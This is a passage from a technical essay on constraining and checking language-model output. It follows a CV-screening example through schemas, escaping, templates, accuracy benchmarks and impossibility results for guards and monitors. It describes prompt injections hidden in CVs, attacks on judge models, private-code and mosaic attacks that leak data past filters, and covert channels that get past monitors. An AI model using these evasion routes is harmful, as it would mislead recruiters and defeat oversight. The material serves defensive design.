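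Patterns do very little to restrict meaning, however. Suppose the company allows only lower-case letters and spaces. The maximum capacity falls to about 2,380 bits, but Shannon's test passages used the same 27 symbols and were readable. The pattern would still allow a plea for an interview or a description of someone's illness. It would also block legitimate text, including dates, the name O'Brien and the programming language C++.

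Banning phrases restricts the content more directly. The company could reject any summary that contains the word "interview", which would catch the example above. But this would miss "please meet her this week" and reject an accurate summary of an auditor who "interviewed suppliers". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that lists of blocked and allowed items may be incomplete or out of date, and can make a system less useful. A list works well for specific strings that should never appear, such as the name of a confidential project. It can't recognise the same idea in different words, and checking meaning is much harder than matching strings.

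Escaping makes text harmless to a particular program. On a web page, the software converts characters that would start code into a form that the browser displays as ordinary text. For databases, OWASP recommends parameterised queries, which send the value separately from the command so that the database can't treat the value as part of the command. OWASP also recommends a content security policy, a setting that limits which scripts and other resources a web page may load.

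Text fields still need escaping after the JSON is validated, because a script inside a JSON string is a valid string. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man's *Artificial Intelligence Insecure Output Handling* lists validation and escaping as separate measures, along with limiting privileges and never running model output automatically. The right form of escaping depends on where the text is going, so a summary that appears on a web page and in a log needs to be escaped differently for each.

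When it works, escaping removes nearly all of the risk that a conventional program will run the text as code. It is designed to preserve the words, so the recruiter still reads the same request for an interview. Escaping also has no equivalent for text passed to a second language model. A browser has fixed rules about which characters begin a command, but a language model doesn't, so no set of characters is certain to stop it from acting on a sentence.

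Another option is to hide the summary until the recruiter has made her decision. She would see only the label and the score, and could open the text after recording her choice. This prevents the summary from influencing that choice, unless she goes back and changes it. But she has to decide without the explanation the summary was supposed to provide, and the private details remain in the system for the next person who opens the file. If no one needs to read the text, the company should delete the field.

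In a design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues take from Willison, one model reads the untrusted material and another decides what to do. The second model is protected because it handles the text only as a named variable and never sees its contents. But if the text then goes into an email, it can still carry private data or new instructions to the email's recipients and to any assistant that reads their mail.

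A fixed template restricts the output most, because the model that reads the CV no longer chooses the wording. The company might write "[number] years in [field], [number] as team lead. Experience with the advertised software: [yes or no]." If both numbers run from 0 to 50 and there are 20 fields to choose from, the template has about 104,000 possible versions, or just under 17 bits. A CV can no longer make the model request an interview or describe an illness. But if the company adds "[latest employer]" and lets the model fill it with any string, that slot allows free text again and undoes much of the restriction.

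Templates also make summaries less informative, since they can report only what their author thought to include. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a model write the template from the recruiter's question and the job advert, without access to the CVs, but they expect that the user may have to work hard to get a good template this way. They also point out that a hostile CV can still affect the values, for example by tricking the model that reads it into reporting many years of experience. If a candidate has worked in payroll for two years and the model enters 12, the sentence still fits the template and every slot holds a permitted value.

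## Why schema-valid output can be wrong or unsafe

A schema defines which values may appear in the output, but it contains no information about the subject being described, so it can't be used to detect a false value. For example, if a schema allows 12 as a number of years, a filled template that reports 12 years of payroll experience for a candidate who has two will still pass validation.

### Valid, correct and safe

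An output is correct if its statements match the facts and its decision follows from the company's hiring criteria. A program can check validity using only the output and the schema. Checking correctness also requires the CV, and sometimes facts that the CV doesn't contain. Safety depends on the company's policy and on what happens to the output next, including who reads it. An output can therefore have one of these properties without the others.

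| What the assistant returns | Valid | Correct | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair assessment, with the label written "Hold" instead of "hold" | No | Yes | Yes |
| A summary that gives two years as team lead instead of three, with no effect on the decision | Yes | No | Yes |
| An accurate summary that mentions the candidate's epilepsy | Yes | Yes | No |
| "interview" and 95 for an unlicensed candidate whose CV contains a hidden instruction | Yes | No | No |

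The candidate with epilepsy mentioned her condition to explain a gap in her employment, and the summary repeats what she wrote. If the hiring rules require the assistant to leave out health information, the summary violates them even though it is accurate. A more accurate model wouldn't solve this and might disclose more, because it would miss fewer details.

In the last row, the attacker wants a label that is already on the list. If anything, the mask helps the attacker slightly, because it ensures that the hijacked answer is in a form the software can act on.

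Hiring decisions rarely have one agreed right answer, so researchers usually measure correctness on tasks that do, such as reading a receipt or solving a maths problem. These tests involve no attacker, so their error rates apply to input that isn't designed to mislead the model.

### How often valid output is wrong

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, then compared each returned value with a reference answer. On 5,000 text records, the best model got 83.0% of the values right. GPT-5.4 met the schema on 99.97% of the records but got every value right on only about 49%. On meeting transcripts, the best model got only 23.7% of the values right. One transcript gave a product's target market as people aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35", an error that someone would notice only by checking the transcript.

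These figures probably overstate the number of errors that would matter. The scoring required an exact match, so "United States" got no credit where the reference answer was "American", and a correct list in a different order lost marks. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning where they could. They work for JigsawStack, which has its own model in the ranking. Still, the gap between validity and accuracy appeared in all 21 models.

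Improving validity doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. *LLMStructBench* (2026), which tests extraction from everyday emails, found that the choice of prompting strategy shifts errors between invalid documents and wrong values. A team that tunes its prompt until every answer parses could end up with more wrong values.

### Which errors a mask removes

Chavan tested this on five small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model did 14 tasks: five required JSON objects, three required data matching a given schema, three required function calls, and three required extracting details from a business card, a receipt and a software log. Each model did every task three times, once without a mask, once with Outlines and once with XGrammar, for a total of 210 evaluations. The models always took the most probable token, so random sampling did not affect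 the comparison.

Both engines brought every model to 100% schema validity. They also raised content accuracy, scored from 0 to 1, for four of the five models, though not always to 1.

| Model | Valid without a mask | Accuracy without a mask | Accuracy with Outlines | Accuracy with XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 0.871 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 0.771 | 0.929 | 0.986 |
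| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 0.777 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 0.929 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The improvements are large and suggest that masking fixes more than appearances. With XGrammar, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher than the 3-billion-parameter one without masking. The receipt task shows how masking can raise scores. Two models read the price correctly but wrote it as text, "4.98" or "$4.98", where the schema required a number. Masking forced them to write a number, and their score on that task went from 0 to 1.

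Much of the improvement probably came from repairs like this. Without a mask, Llama-3.2-1B failed the schema on three of the 14 tasks. Scoring zero on those three would lower its average accuracy by 0.214, and its accuracy rose by 0.215 with the mask.

The mask didn't help when the model left out part of the task. One task required two function calls (structured requests to other software), one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B produced only the search call, with or without a mask, and scored 0.2 each time. The schema required a list of at least one call, so a list with only the search was valid. The model's overall score with XGrammar was 0.943, which matches the average of 0.2 on this task and full marks on the other 13.

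A schema that required at least two calls would have blocked that answer, but only someone who already knew that the request needed two calls could have written it. Even with that schema, the model could have searched twice and never sent the email.

On the same task, Llama-3.2-1B with XGrammar made both calls and got full marks, but the body of its email was an empty numbered list, "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Like the schema, the scoring didn't check what the required parameters contained, only that they were present.

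The study has one author, who designed the tasks by hand, and a single task can move a model's average by seven percentage points. Its results don't show how often large models make such mistakes, and nobody was trying to mislead the models. The missing call and the empty email mainly show that the failure exists.

### Whether the format itself causes errors

Chavan's results suggest that masking mostly helps, but other researchers have found that it can make answers much worse. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) compared asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema that had room only for the answer. Across three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, enforcing the schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered answer accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

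The share of usable correct answers fell much less, from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the correct answers the models gave without masking were in JSON that the software couldn't use. With masking, the software received almost as many correct answers as before, but far more wrong ones in valid JSON. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate with masking.

Ray's calendar test is more worrying because broken JSON can't explain the result. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries, first with the prompt asking for the format and then with the engine enforcing it. Every entry was valid under both methods, but the share that were right fell from 91.5% with prompting to 48.0% with enforcement. Nearly all the new errors were in the length of the meeting. In one case, a request for 30 minutes became an entry for 180, which the schema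 allowed because it accepted any whole number from 1 up.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that the mask itself isn't to blame for results like these. They offer a short proof. Let $y^*$ be the right answer and $p(y^*)$ its probability without a mask. At each step on the way to $y^*$, the mask leaves some share of the probability in place. Let $Z^*$ be the product of those shares. Rescaling then gives:

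$$p'(y^*)=\frac{p(y^*)}{Z^*}\ge p(y^*)$$

The inequality holds because $Z^*$ is at most 1. The proof assumes that the prompt, the output format and any earlier reasoning stay the same, and that the schema allows the right answer. In tests on eleven open models, masking matched or beat free generation when the prompt and format were the same.

The assumption about the right answer fails for the CV assistant when a scan is unreadable and the list has no label like "cannot_assess".

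The proof also concerns accuracy, but a guardrail has to limit the wrong answers that software acts on. Suppose the right decision is "reject", and the model gives "reject" a probability of 0.50, "interview" 0.30 and unlisted wording 0.20. Masking rules out the unlisted wording, which raises "reject" to 0.625 and "interview" to 0.375. The assistant becomes more accurate but also invites more unsuitable candidates, because valid wrong answers replace some of the invalid ones that a program would have caught.

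Ray's calendar result is consistent with the proof, but something besides the removal of invalid entries must have changed. The model was already writing valid entries, so a mask that removed only invalid ones should have made little difference. The engine may have accepted a narrower range of spacing or field orders than the model normally used, although Ray did not isolate the cause of the measured loss.

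Researchers also disagree about whether requesting a format or enforcing it does more harm. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that requesting a format lowered the scores of six open models by 3.9 percentage points on average, while enforcing it lowered them by 1.6. Three of the four commercial models tested lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) instead found that most of the loss came from enforcement, which lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

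In an earlier test, however, Geng and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on three reasoning tasks, and all four open-source engines matched or improved on its unmasked accuracy. On school-level maths problems, its accuracy rose from 80.1% to as much as 83.8%. Because the same model lost a quarter of its accuracy in another setup, these gains are good evidence that the details of the setup matter.

One such detail is whether the model has room to reason before it answers. The form in Geng and colleagues' test had a "reasoning" field followed by an "answer" field. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found that GPT-4o scored 56.3% on hard maths problems when it could reason freely, but 17.0% when the form had only an answer field. Adding a reasoning field raised accuracy to 58.7%. Fan used instructions and providers' built-in JSON and function-calling modes, and didn't test grammar-based masks, so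 these losses don't depend on masking. A long form can also use up the token limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with a detailed schema, but recovered to 84.0% with four times as many tokens.

The CV form has this weakness because it asks for the decision first and the summary last. Unless the model reasons before starting the form, it commits to "reject" or "interview" before writing anything about the candidate. The company could let the model assess the CV in ordinary prose, then fill in the form in a second call. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this approach recovered most of the lost accuracy. However, the assessment adds more free text, so the software should discard it before it reaches the recruiter.

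Masking tends to work well for choosing from a fixed list, as the "decision" field requires. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) compared methods on four classification datasets, and masking was the most accurate in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset.

Masking can make a model less likely to decline when no option fits, even if the schema lets it decline. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave three small models a user's request and ten possible tools, and told them to answer "None" if no tool fitted. The mask always allowed "None", but the models correctly gave that answer clearly less often with the mask than without it in four of six combinations of model and language, and clearly more often in no combination. The largest drop was 29.5 percentage points. When one of the tools did fit, the masked models chose it more often.

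The mask didn't cause all of that drop, because the masked models also had to answer on one line. For the smallest model in Korean, the one-line limit alone caused a 20-point drop, and the mask restored 19.5 points. But a company that adds "cannot_assess" to its list should test whether the model uses the label on CVs that nobody could assess, rather than assume that it will.

### Rules that compare fields

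A company can catch some valid but wrong outputs with extra checks after generation. Cross-field rules, which test whether the parts of an output agree, are the simplest of these checks. The company might require a score of at least 60 for "interview", or add a "licence_held" field and block "interview" when its value is "no". Few engines can enforce conditions like these, so the rules usually go into ordinary code.

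Such rules catch real mistakes. They would stop "interview" with a score of 0, and they would stop a crude injection that changes the decision but leaves the score alone. They can't catch a false account that agrees with itself:

```json
{
  "decision": "interview",
  "score": 92,
  "licence_held": "yes",
  "summary": "Twelve years in payroll, four as team lead. Holds the required licence."
}
```

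Suppose this output is accurate for one applicant. A second applicant has two years' experience and no licence, but a hidden instruction in his CV makes the model return exactly the same output. Adding more rules doesn't help, because the rules check only the output, and any rule that rejects it for the second applicant also rejects it for the first.

An attacker who learns the rules can ask the model for a score and summary that satisfy them. Even without an attacker, retrying can make a contradictory output consistent but wrong. If the model returns "interview" with a score of 30 and the program asks it to fix the mismatch, the model might raise the score to 75 even though the decision was the mistake. Sending the original output to a person instead preserves the evidence that something went wrong.

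### Checks against records and second opinions

A check needs information from outside the output to tell the two applicants apart. If the licensing body keeps a public register, the software can look up the licence number and compare the name and expiry date. Text in a CV can't change the register, so this check resists injection much better than any rule about the output. It can still fail if the register is inaccurate or the applicant supplies the licence number of someone else with the same name. Most claims in a CV, such as four years as a team lead, aren't in any register.

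The company can also compare the output with the CV. This would catch a model that changed two years to 12, just as comparing Ray's 180-minute meeting with the request would have caught that error, because the request said 30. But the comparison only shows that the output matches the source. If the applicant lied and wrote "12 years", a faithful summary would repeat the lie and pass the check.

Neither comparison protects the candidate with epilepsy, because her summary matches her CV and a medical record would only confirm it. She needs a check that recognises health information however it is worded and applies the company's policy to it.

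The company can give a second language model the CV, the output and the hiring rules, and ask it whether the output is accurate and acceptable. This model can handle differences in wording that make simple comparisons fail. In Lee and colleagues' maths tests, automatic matching missed correct answers written in an unfamiliar format, so they used a model to do the marking. Singh and colleagues used one alongside human review to flag missing or unsupported values in their reference answers. Even after both checks, sampling suggested that about 3% of the text records still contained errors, although the documents weren't written to deceive.

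A judge is also more exposed to attack than a register because it has to read the CV, where a hidden instruction can target the judge as well as the assistant. Adversarial testing is needed to measure how well judges resist such attacks, since a judge that marks ordinary documents accurately may still fail on those written to manipulate it.

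## Whether a checker can decide what a text means or does

Testing can't show that a judge will never make a mistake, because nobody can try it on every text it might receive. A mathematical proof can sometimes settle whether it will. Three groups of researchers have proved results about checks on language-model output, but each result depends on assumptions that may not hold for a system like the CV assistant.

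### Sound, permissive and exact guards

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) define a policy as the set of outputs that a system forbids. A guard is a program that receives a prompt and an output and must always either block the output or pass it.

A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Soundness alone is easy to achieve by blocking everything, as is permissiveness alone by passing everything.

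Suppose the policy forbids any summary that reveals a candidate's health. A guard that blocks the word "health" isn't sound, because it passes "she has epilepsy". It isn't permissive either, because it blocks "six years in health and safety".

The clamp on the "decision" field is an exact guard for the policy "only reject, hold or interview", but the company's hiring rules are a different policy. They don't quite fit the definition of a policy as a fixed set of outputs, because whether "interview" is acceptable depends on the CV. One solution is to treat the CV and the completed form as a single text.

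### Decidable and undecidable policies

A policy is decidable if some algorithm, however slow, can take any text and correctly report in finite time whether the policy forbids it.

A program can decide whether a text is on a list of allowed values by comparing it with each value in turn. It can also decide whether a text contains a banned phrase. A finite automaton, like the one behind the "decision" mask, can do this in one step per character. It can handle a little context too, for example by banning a word unless a particular second word comes straight after it.

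A policy is harder to check when it concerns what a text does. Suppose the company lets the assistant write short scripts to reorganise its records, but forbids any script that would delete the archive. Searching for a delete command isn't enough, because the command might be in a part of the script that never runs. The checker could run the script on a copy of the records, but a script that is still running after an hour might delete the archive a minute later or might never delete it.

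Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The algorithm would be wrong about that program, so it can't exist.

The archive policy has the same problem. For any program $e$, one can write a script that runs $e$ without touching the records and deletes the archive exactly when $e$ stops. A checker that could always tell whether a script deletes the archive could therefore tell whether any given program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

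Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that a policy that judges programs only by their behaviour is undecidable unless it forbids all programs or none. Rice's original version covers the results programs return. Amer and colleagues prove a version for the actions programs perform, because a program can do damage without ever returning a result.

Small changes to a policy can make it decidable. A checker can enforce "must not delete the archive within the first million steps" by running each script for a million steps. It can also judge every script correctly if it can calculate a maximum running time from each script's text. Restricting the format of scripts doesn't help if they can still compute anything, so putting a script inside schema-valid JSON doesn't make the archive policy decidable.

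Some policies about truth are undecidable too. A theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel implies that no algorithm can sort every sentence about adding and multiplying whole numbers into true and false, though one can if the sentences involve only addition.

### When an exact guard exists

The central theorem of Amer and colleagues concerns a generator that can produce every finite string. It has two parts:

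- A decidable policy has an exact guard, and an undecidable one doesn't.
- Any guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If it is sound, there is no end to the permitted outputs it blocks, and if it is permissive, there is no end to the forbidden ones it lets through.

Half of the first part is immediate, because an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. For the other half, let $B$ be the set of forbidden outputs. Suppose someone has an exact guard $F$, which returns 1 to block and 0 to pass, and wants to know whether $B$ contains a text $w$. The guard needs a prompt as well as an output, so they try every combination of prompt and random seed until the generator produces $w$. This search must end, because the generator can produce every string. If $\pi(w)$ is the prompt they find, then:

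$$F(\pi(w),w)=1 \iff w\in B$$

The search followed by the guard is therefore an algorithm that decides the policy. If the policy is undecidable, no such guard can exist.

The second part follows by contradiction. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, someone could list them in a table of corrections. The guard and the table together would then decide the policy, which is impossible.

The theorem covers anything that runs on a computer, including a guard that is a language model. For an undecidable policy, any guard that makes random choices gives the wrong verdict on some output at least half the time, so running it repeatedly and taking a majority vote wouldn't make its verdict on that output reliable.

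If a policy forbids infinitely many strings, no algorithm can take the code of an arbitrary guard and always decide correctly whether the guard is sound. This is true even of decidable policies, such as a ban on certain phrases. People can still prove that a particular guard is sound, as engineers have done when verifying particular operating-system kernels.

The paper is a preprint, but it rests on decades-old results by Turing, Gödel and Rice, and the proof of its main theorem is only a few lines long. Amer and colleagues acknowledge that several of their individual results are close to known ones.

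It is less clear how far the theorem applies to free text that people read. Amer and colleagues prove that a policy against messages that lead their recipient to a harmful action is undecidable, but only for an idealised recipient who can carry out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They state that the result is not a theorem about persuasion, and no recruiter is like that idealised recipient. Asking whether the rule "no summary may mislead the recruiter" is decidable also requires a definition of "mislead" precise enough to classify every possible summary as misleading or not.

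### Length limits and private codes

A model with a maximum output length can produce only finitely many strings, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Any set of forbidden outputs is finite, and a program can decide a finite set by storing it as a list. For any precisely defined policy on the CV assistant's summary, some table lists the correct verdict for each of the roughly $10^{991}$ possible versions, so an exact guard exists.

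A correct guard for a given length limit exists mathematically, but that doesn't mean anyone can build it. If a policy is undecidable without a length limit, no single algorithm can take a length limit and produce the correct guard for it. Amer and colleagues add that this doesn't make any particular guard impossible or resource-intensive to build. The theorem therefore gives no reason to be optimistic or pessimistic about building a guard for the CV assistant.

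Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues reached a bleaker conclusion about limited outputs in an earlier paper, *LLM Censorship* (2023). They also start from Rice's theorem. Since language models can write programs, a filter would have to solve an undecidable problem to judge those programs by their behaviour. They accept that this doesn't strictly apply to real systems, where inputs, outputs and memory are finite, but point to virus detection as evidence that judging programs is hard in practice.

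Glukhov and colleagues' second result, which doesn't depend on unlimited length, concerns a user who knows a reversible code and a model that can write its answers in that code. They argue that if a text is forbidden, its coded version should be forbidden too whenever the reader can decode it. But for any forbidden text and any permitted text, some code turns the first into the second. A filter that checks only the output, without information about which codes the reader knows, can't rule out that a harmless-looking answer encodes a forbidden one. They conclude that the only consistent policies are to permit everything or to permit nothing.

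This is compatible with the claim that limited outputs always have an exact guard, because the two papers define a policy differently. Amer and colleagues define it as a fixed set of strings, while for Glukhov and colleagues, whether a string is forbidden depends on what its reader can decode. Suppose "keen cyclist, lives locally" is an ordinary remark to most readers, but one reader has agreed with somebody that it stands for a health condition. A guard for a fixed set has to give the string the same verdict for everyone, so even if it applies that verdict perfectly, it will be wrong either for that reader or for the others.

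"Permit nothing" is a decidable policy, and a guard that blocks everything enforces it exactly. The problem with private codes is therefore that the only policies that fit the requirement are useless, not that a computer can't apply them.

The result makes the demanding assumption that the model can apply any code the user specifies. Glukhov and colleagues note that language models make mistakes on such tasks, although software tools can help. The result also covers only filters that look at the output alone, so it does not apply to filters that also read the user's request or examine the model's internal state.

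The result applies better to jailbreaks than to prompt injections, because a jailbreaker both writes the request and reads the answer. With the CV assistant, the applicant writes the input and the recruiter reads the output. An applicant could still plant instructions in a CV, but an encoded summary would mean nothing to a recruiter who couldn't decode it.

### Harm assembled from permitted parts

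A guard that judges each output correctly on its own can still miss harm that arises only when someone combines several outputs. Suppose one CV summary mentions that a candidate was the only woman on a named payroll team, and the summary of a former colleague's CV mentions that he took over when the team's only woman left because of illness. Someone who reads both can infer that the candidate was ill, although neither summary alone reveals an identifiable person's health.

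Glukhov and colleagues use the term "mosaic prompts" for attacks in which a user collects permitted pieces in separate conversations and then combines them. The filter checks each piece without access to the others. Even a filter that permits only two outputs can let through any text, one bit per answer, if the user makes enough requests and the model follows instructions reliably.

This matters for clamped fields because the 8.2-bit limit on the decision and score applies to each response separately. Five responses are enough to leak a ten-digit phone number. A company worried about leaks from clamped fields would have to limit or monitor the number of responses as well as their format.

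These attacks aren't always useful, because the user has to know how the pieces fit together, and sometimes that means already knowing the answer. For example, any text consists of letters, but a user who can get single letters from a model learns nothing unless they know which ones to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues therefore suggest assessing the practical risk case by case. *Position* (2024), the version they published at the machine-learning conference ICML, presents both verifying what an output means and spotting threats spread over several outputs as fundamental limitations. Amer and colleagues exclude combined outputs from their analysis.

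### Filters with less time than the model

Even if an exact guard exists, it may take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters with limited computing time. Its proofs assume that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

The main assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a chosen amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The best-known design asks the solver to start with a number $r$ and square it $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$ each time:

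$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

Here $n$ is the product of two secret prime numbers. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

A filter that has to answer quickly can't open a puzzle that a slower, more powerful model can. Ball and colleagues use this gap to prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no much faster filter can tell apart from the innocent ones. They prove three further results about filters that only accept or reject a text:

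| What the filter reads | Special condition | Filters that can't tell harmful from harmless | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | None, so any user could write the harmful prompt | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
| Prompts | The attacker and the model share a secret key | All efficient filters | One-way functions |
| Prompts | The model has a published key that the attacker uses | All efficient filters | Public-key encryption |
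| Prompts and outputs | The harm may take far longer to compute than the model or filter can run | All efficient filters, even if slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles |

A filter is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message using the published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026, ICLR version) also assumes one-way functions for its main prompt result, because that result requires puzzles that look like random data.

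The speed gap is realistic. Ball and colleagues describe Llama Guard 4, a filter model with about 12 billion parameters, as much smaller than models such as GPT-5. A filter as large as the model it protects would add delay and cost.

The model in the proof is less realistic. It checks each prompt for a hidden puzzle, solves any it finds and follows the instruction inside. The 2025 paper calls this behaviour contrived. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body that can't inspect a model needs a filter that works on every model, so a single counterexample is enough. That is a good argument against promising that an external filter will work on any model, but it gives much less reason to expect a particular filter to fail on a particular model. Their broader conclusion, that filters outside the model can't achieve safety, holds only if "safety" means a guarantee that covers every possible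 model.

The output result also relies on a measure of harm designed for the proof, under which a text can be harmful in a way that only a very long computation would reveal. Some real harms may be a little like this, such as Ball and colleagues' example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. A summary that pressures a recruiter probably isn't like this, because it has to influence her in the few seconds she spends reading it. The result doesn't apply to the "decision" field, because the proof needs outputs varied enough to hide something in, and that field has only three possible labels.

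### Average error and expected loss

None of these theorems sets a minimum on how often a guard makes mistakes in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues prove that the average error can be as small as anyone likes, even for an undecidable policy. For any small positive number $\delta$, there is a finite set of outputs that together make up more than $1-\delta$ of everything the system produces. A guard that passes the permitted outputs in that set and blocks everything else is sound, and the chance that it blocks a permitted output is less than $\delta$.

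The construction would suit a help desk that repeatedly sends the same few hundred replies. For CV summaries, which rarely repeat word for word, the list would be too long to compile. The construction still shows that a filter can have a low error rate even when its policy is undecidable, but the error rate of any particular filter has to be measured.

A low average isn't enough when someone is looking for the mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that an attacker is behind a given use of the system, $\sigma$ the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and $\lambda$ the minimum loss when that happens. If no outcome has a negative loss, then:

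$$\text{expected loss per use}\ \ge\ \alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

Suppose one applicant in 200 attacks the CV assistant, 30% of those attacks succeed, and each success costs the company at least £2,000 in wasted interviews and corrections. The expected loss is at least 0.005 × 0.3 × £2,000 = £3 per application, or £30,000 a year if the company receives 10,000 applications a year. This loss is the same even if the guard makes a mistake on only one ordinary summary in a million.

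The theorems don't supply these three numbers, so the company has to estimate them. The success rate is the hardest to estimate, because an adaptive attacker will try to raise it. A sound guard would make it zero, but a rate of zero against one attacker doesn't show that the guard is sound, since another attacker might succeed. The bound also applies to decidable policies if the guard is poor.

Under the formula, the company can also cut its losses without improving the filter. Halving the damage from a successful attack lowers the bound as much as halving the success rate, and limiting what a bad summary can trigger may be easier than recognising one.

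Amer and colleagues argue that a policy rule such as "the system must never output X", where X is defined by meaning or effect, should be replaced with a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated adversary. They warn against treating every wrongly blocked output as harmless, because a guard might withhold a warning that somebody needed. A summary that omits all health information could leave out an applicant's request for wheelchair access at the interview.

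### Watching actions instead of judging text

A guard examines a text before anyone uses it, whereas a monitor watches a program as it runs and can stop it before its next action. Amer and colleagues show that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite sequences of actions are forbidden. Deciding this is often much easier than deciding what a program will do.

No guard can always determine from a script's text whether it will delete the archive. A monitor can instead check each action just before it happens, as the script runs, and stop the script only if the next action is to delete the archive. This prevents every deletion and never stops a script that wouldn't have attempted one.

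This depends on three assumptions: the company can list the harmful actions explicitly, the monitor observes every action, and it can stop each one in time. The second assumption is easy to get wrong, because a monitor that checks for outgoing emails won't detect data leaving in a web request when the recruiter's browser loads an image from a summary. Lampson's covert channels, such as the load on a computer, are even harder to observe. Amer and colleagues treat the research on such channels as a reason to check the assumptions in each system, but they don't conclude that confinement must always fail.

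A monitor that can only stop a program can enforce "never email an applicant's CV to an outside address" but not "eventually answer every applicant", because stopping the program doesn't produce an answer. Monitors that can insert or suppress actions can enforce more policies.

The advantage disappears when an action is harmful because of its content. Showing a summary to the recruiter is an ordinary action that the assistant performs for every candidate. To stop only the misleading summaries, the monitor would have to judge each one before displaying it, which is the same task the guard had. Amer and colleagues prove that if the policy on those texts is undecidable, no monitor can enforce it exactly.

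The company can sometimes move the check to a later action. If the harm from a misleading summary is that an unsuitable candidate gets an interview, a monitor on the booking system could refuse any booking for a candidate whose recorded decision isn't "interview". It could apply that rule exactly without reading the summary, but it would still accept a booking if the recorded decision was wrong.

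## Designs that remove free text and what still gets through

The booking rule is exact because it reads one clamped value and no text. The strongest argument for clamping extends this to a whole system. If the part that can act never receives an outsider's free text, the clamp limits what the outsider can make that part do, even if no model recognises the attack.

### What a clamped boundary guarantees

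Suppose the company splits the CV assistant in two. A reader model opens the CV and returns a value $h$ from a finite set $H$ that the company fixed in advance. The acting part, which may be another model or ordinary code, receives only $h$ and the recruiter's request $u$. If $f(u,h)$ is what it then does, its behaviour must belong to this set, whatever the CV contains:

$$\{f(u,h) : h\in H\}$$

An attacker who completely controls the reader can choose any item in the set but can't add a new one. If $H$ contains only reject, hold and interview, the company can test all three before using the system.

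This guarantee holds only if nothing except $h$ crosses from the reader to the acting part. An error message that quotes the reader's invalid output would carry free text across, and so would a file name chosen by the applicant. The company must also be able to accept every item in the set, because an attacker will pick the one that suits them best.

Security engineers call this kind of split "privilege separation". The term comes from operating systems, where a parent process holds the sensitive privileges and its less trusted child processes can request them only through a narrow interface.

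### Values a model can pass on but not read

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, applied the idea to language models. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and can use tools, such as one that sends email. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison assumes that the quarantined model could start to behave maliciously at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes values between the two models.

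Suppose a user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model generates an instruction to fetch the email, and the controller runs it and stores the text as `VAR1`. The privileged model's next instruction is to summarize `VAR1`. The controller sends the text to the quarantined model, stores the reply as `VAR2`, and reports to the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model's last instruction is to display `VAR2`, and the controller puts the summary on the screen. A command hidden in the email reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools.

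Willison lets the privileged model read the quarantined model's output only when the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories and ordinary code has confirmed that its answer is one of them.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through undoes the protection. It treats whatever the user types as trusted, so it fails if someone persuades the user to paste in hostile text. An attacker could also use the summary on the user's screen to persuade them to copy private data to a website.

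The privileged model also can't base a decision on a value it can't read. For example, it can display a bug report but can't fix the bug the report describes.

### Four types of value that may cross

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) builds on the exception for fixed categories. Its quarantined model can send the privileged model four types of value: integers, floating-point numbers, booleans, and strings from a finite list that the developer has vetted. The privileged model handles free text only as a variable, which it can pass on but not read. The developer enforces these rules with a provider's structured-output feature.

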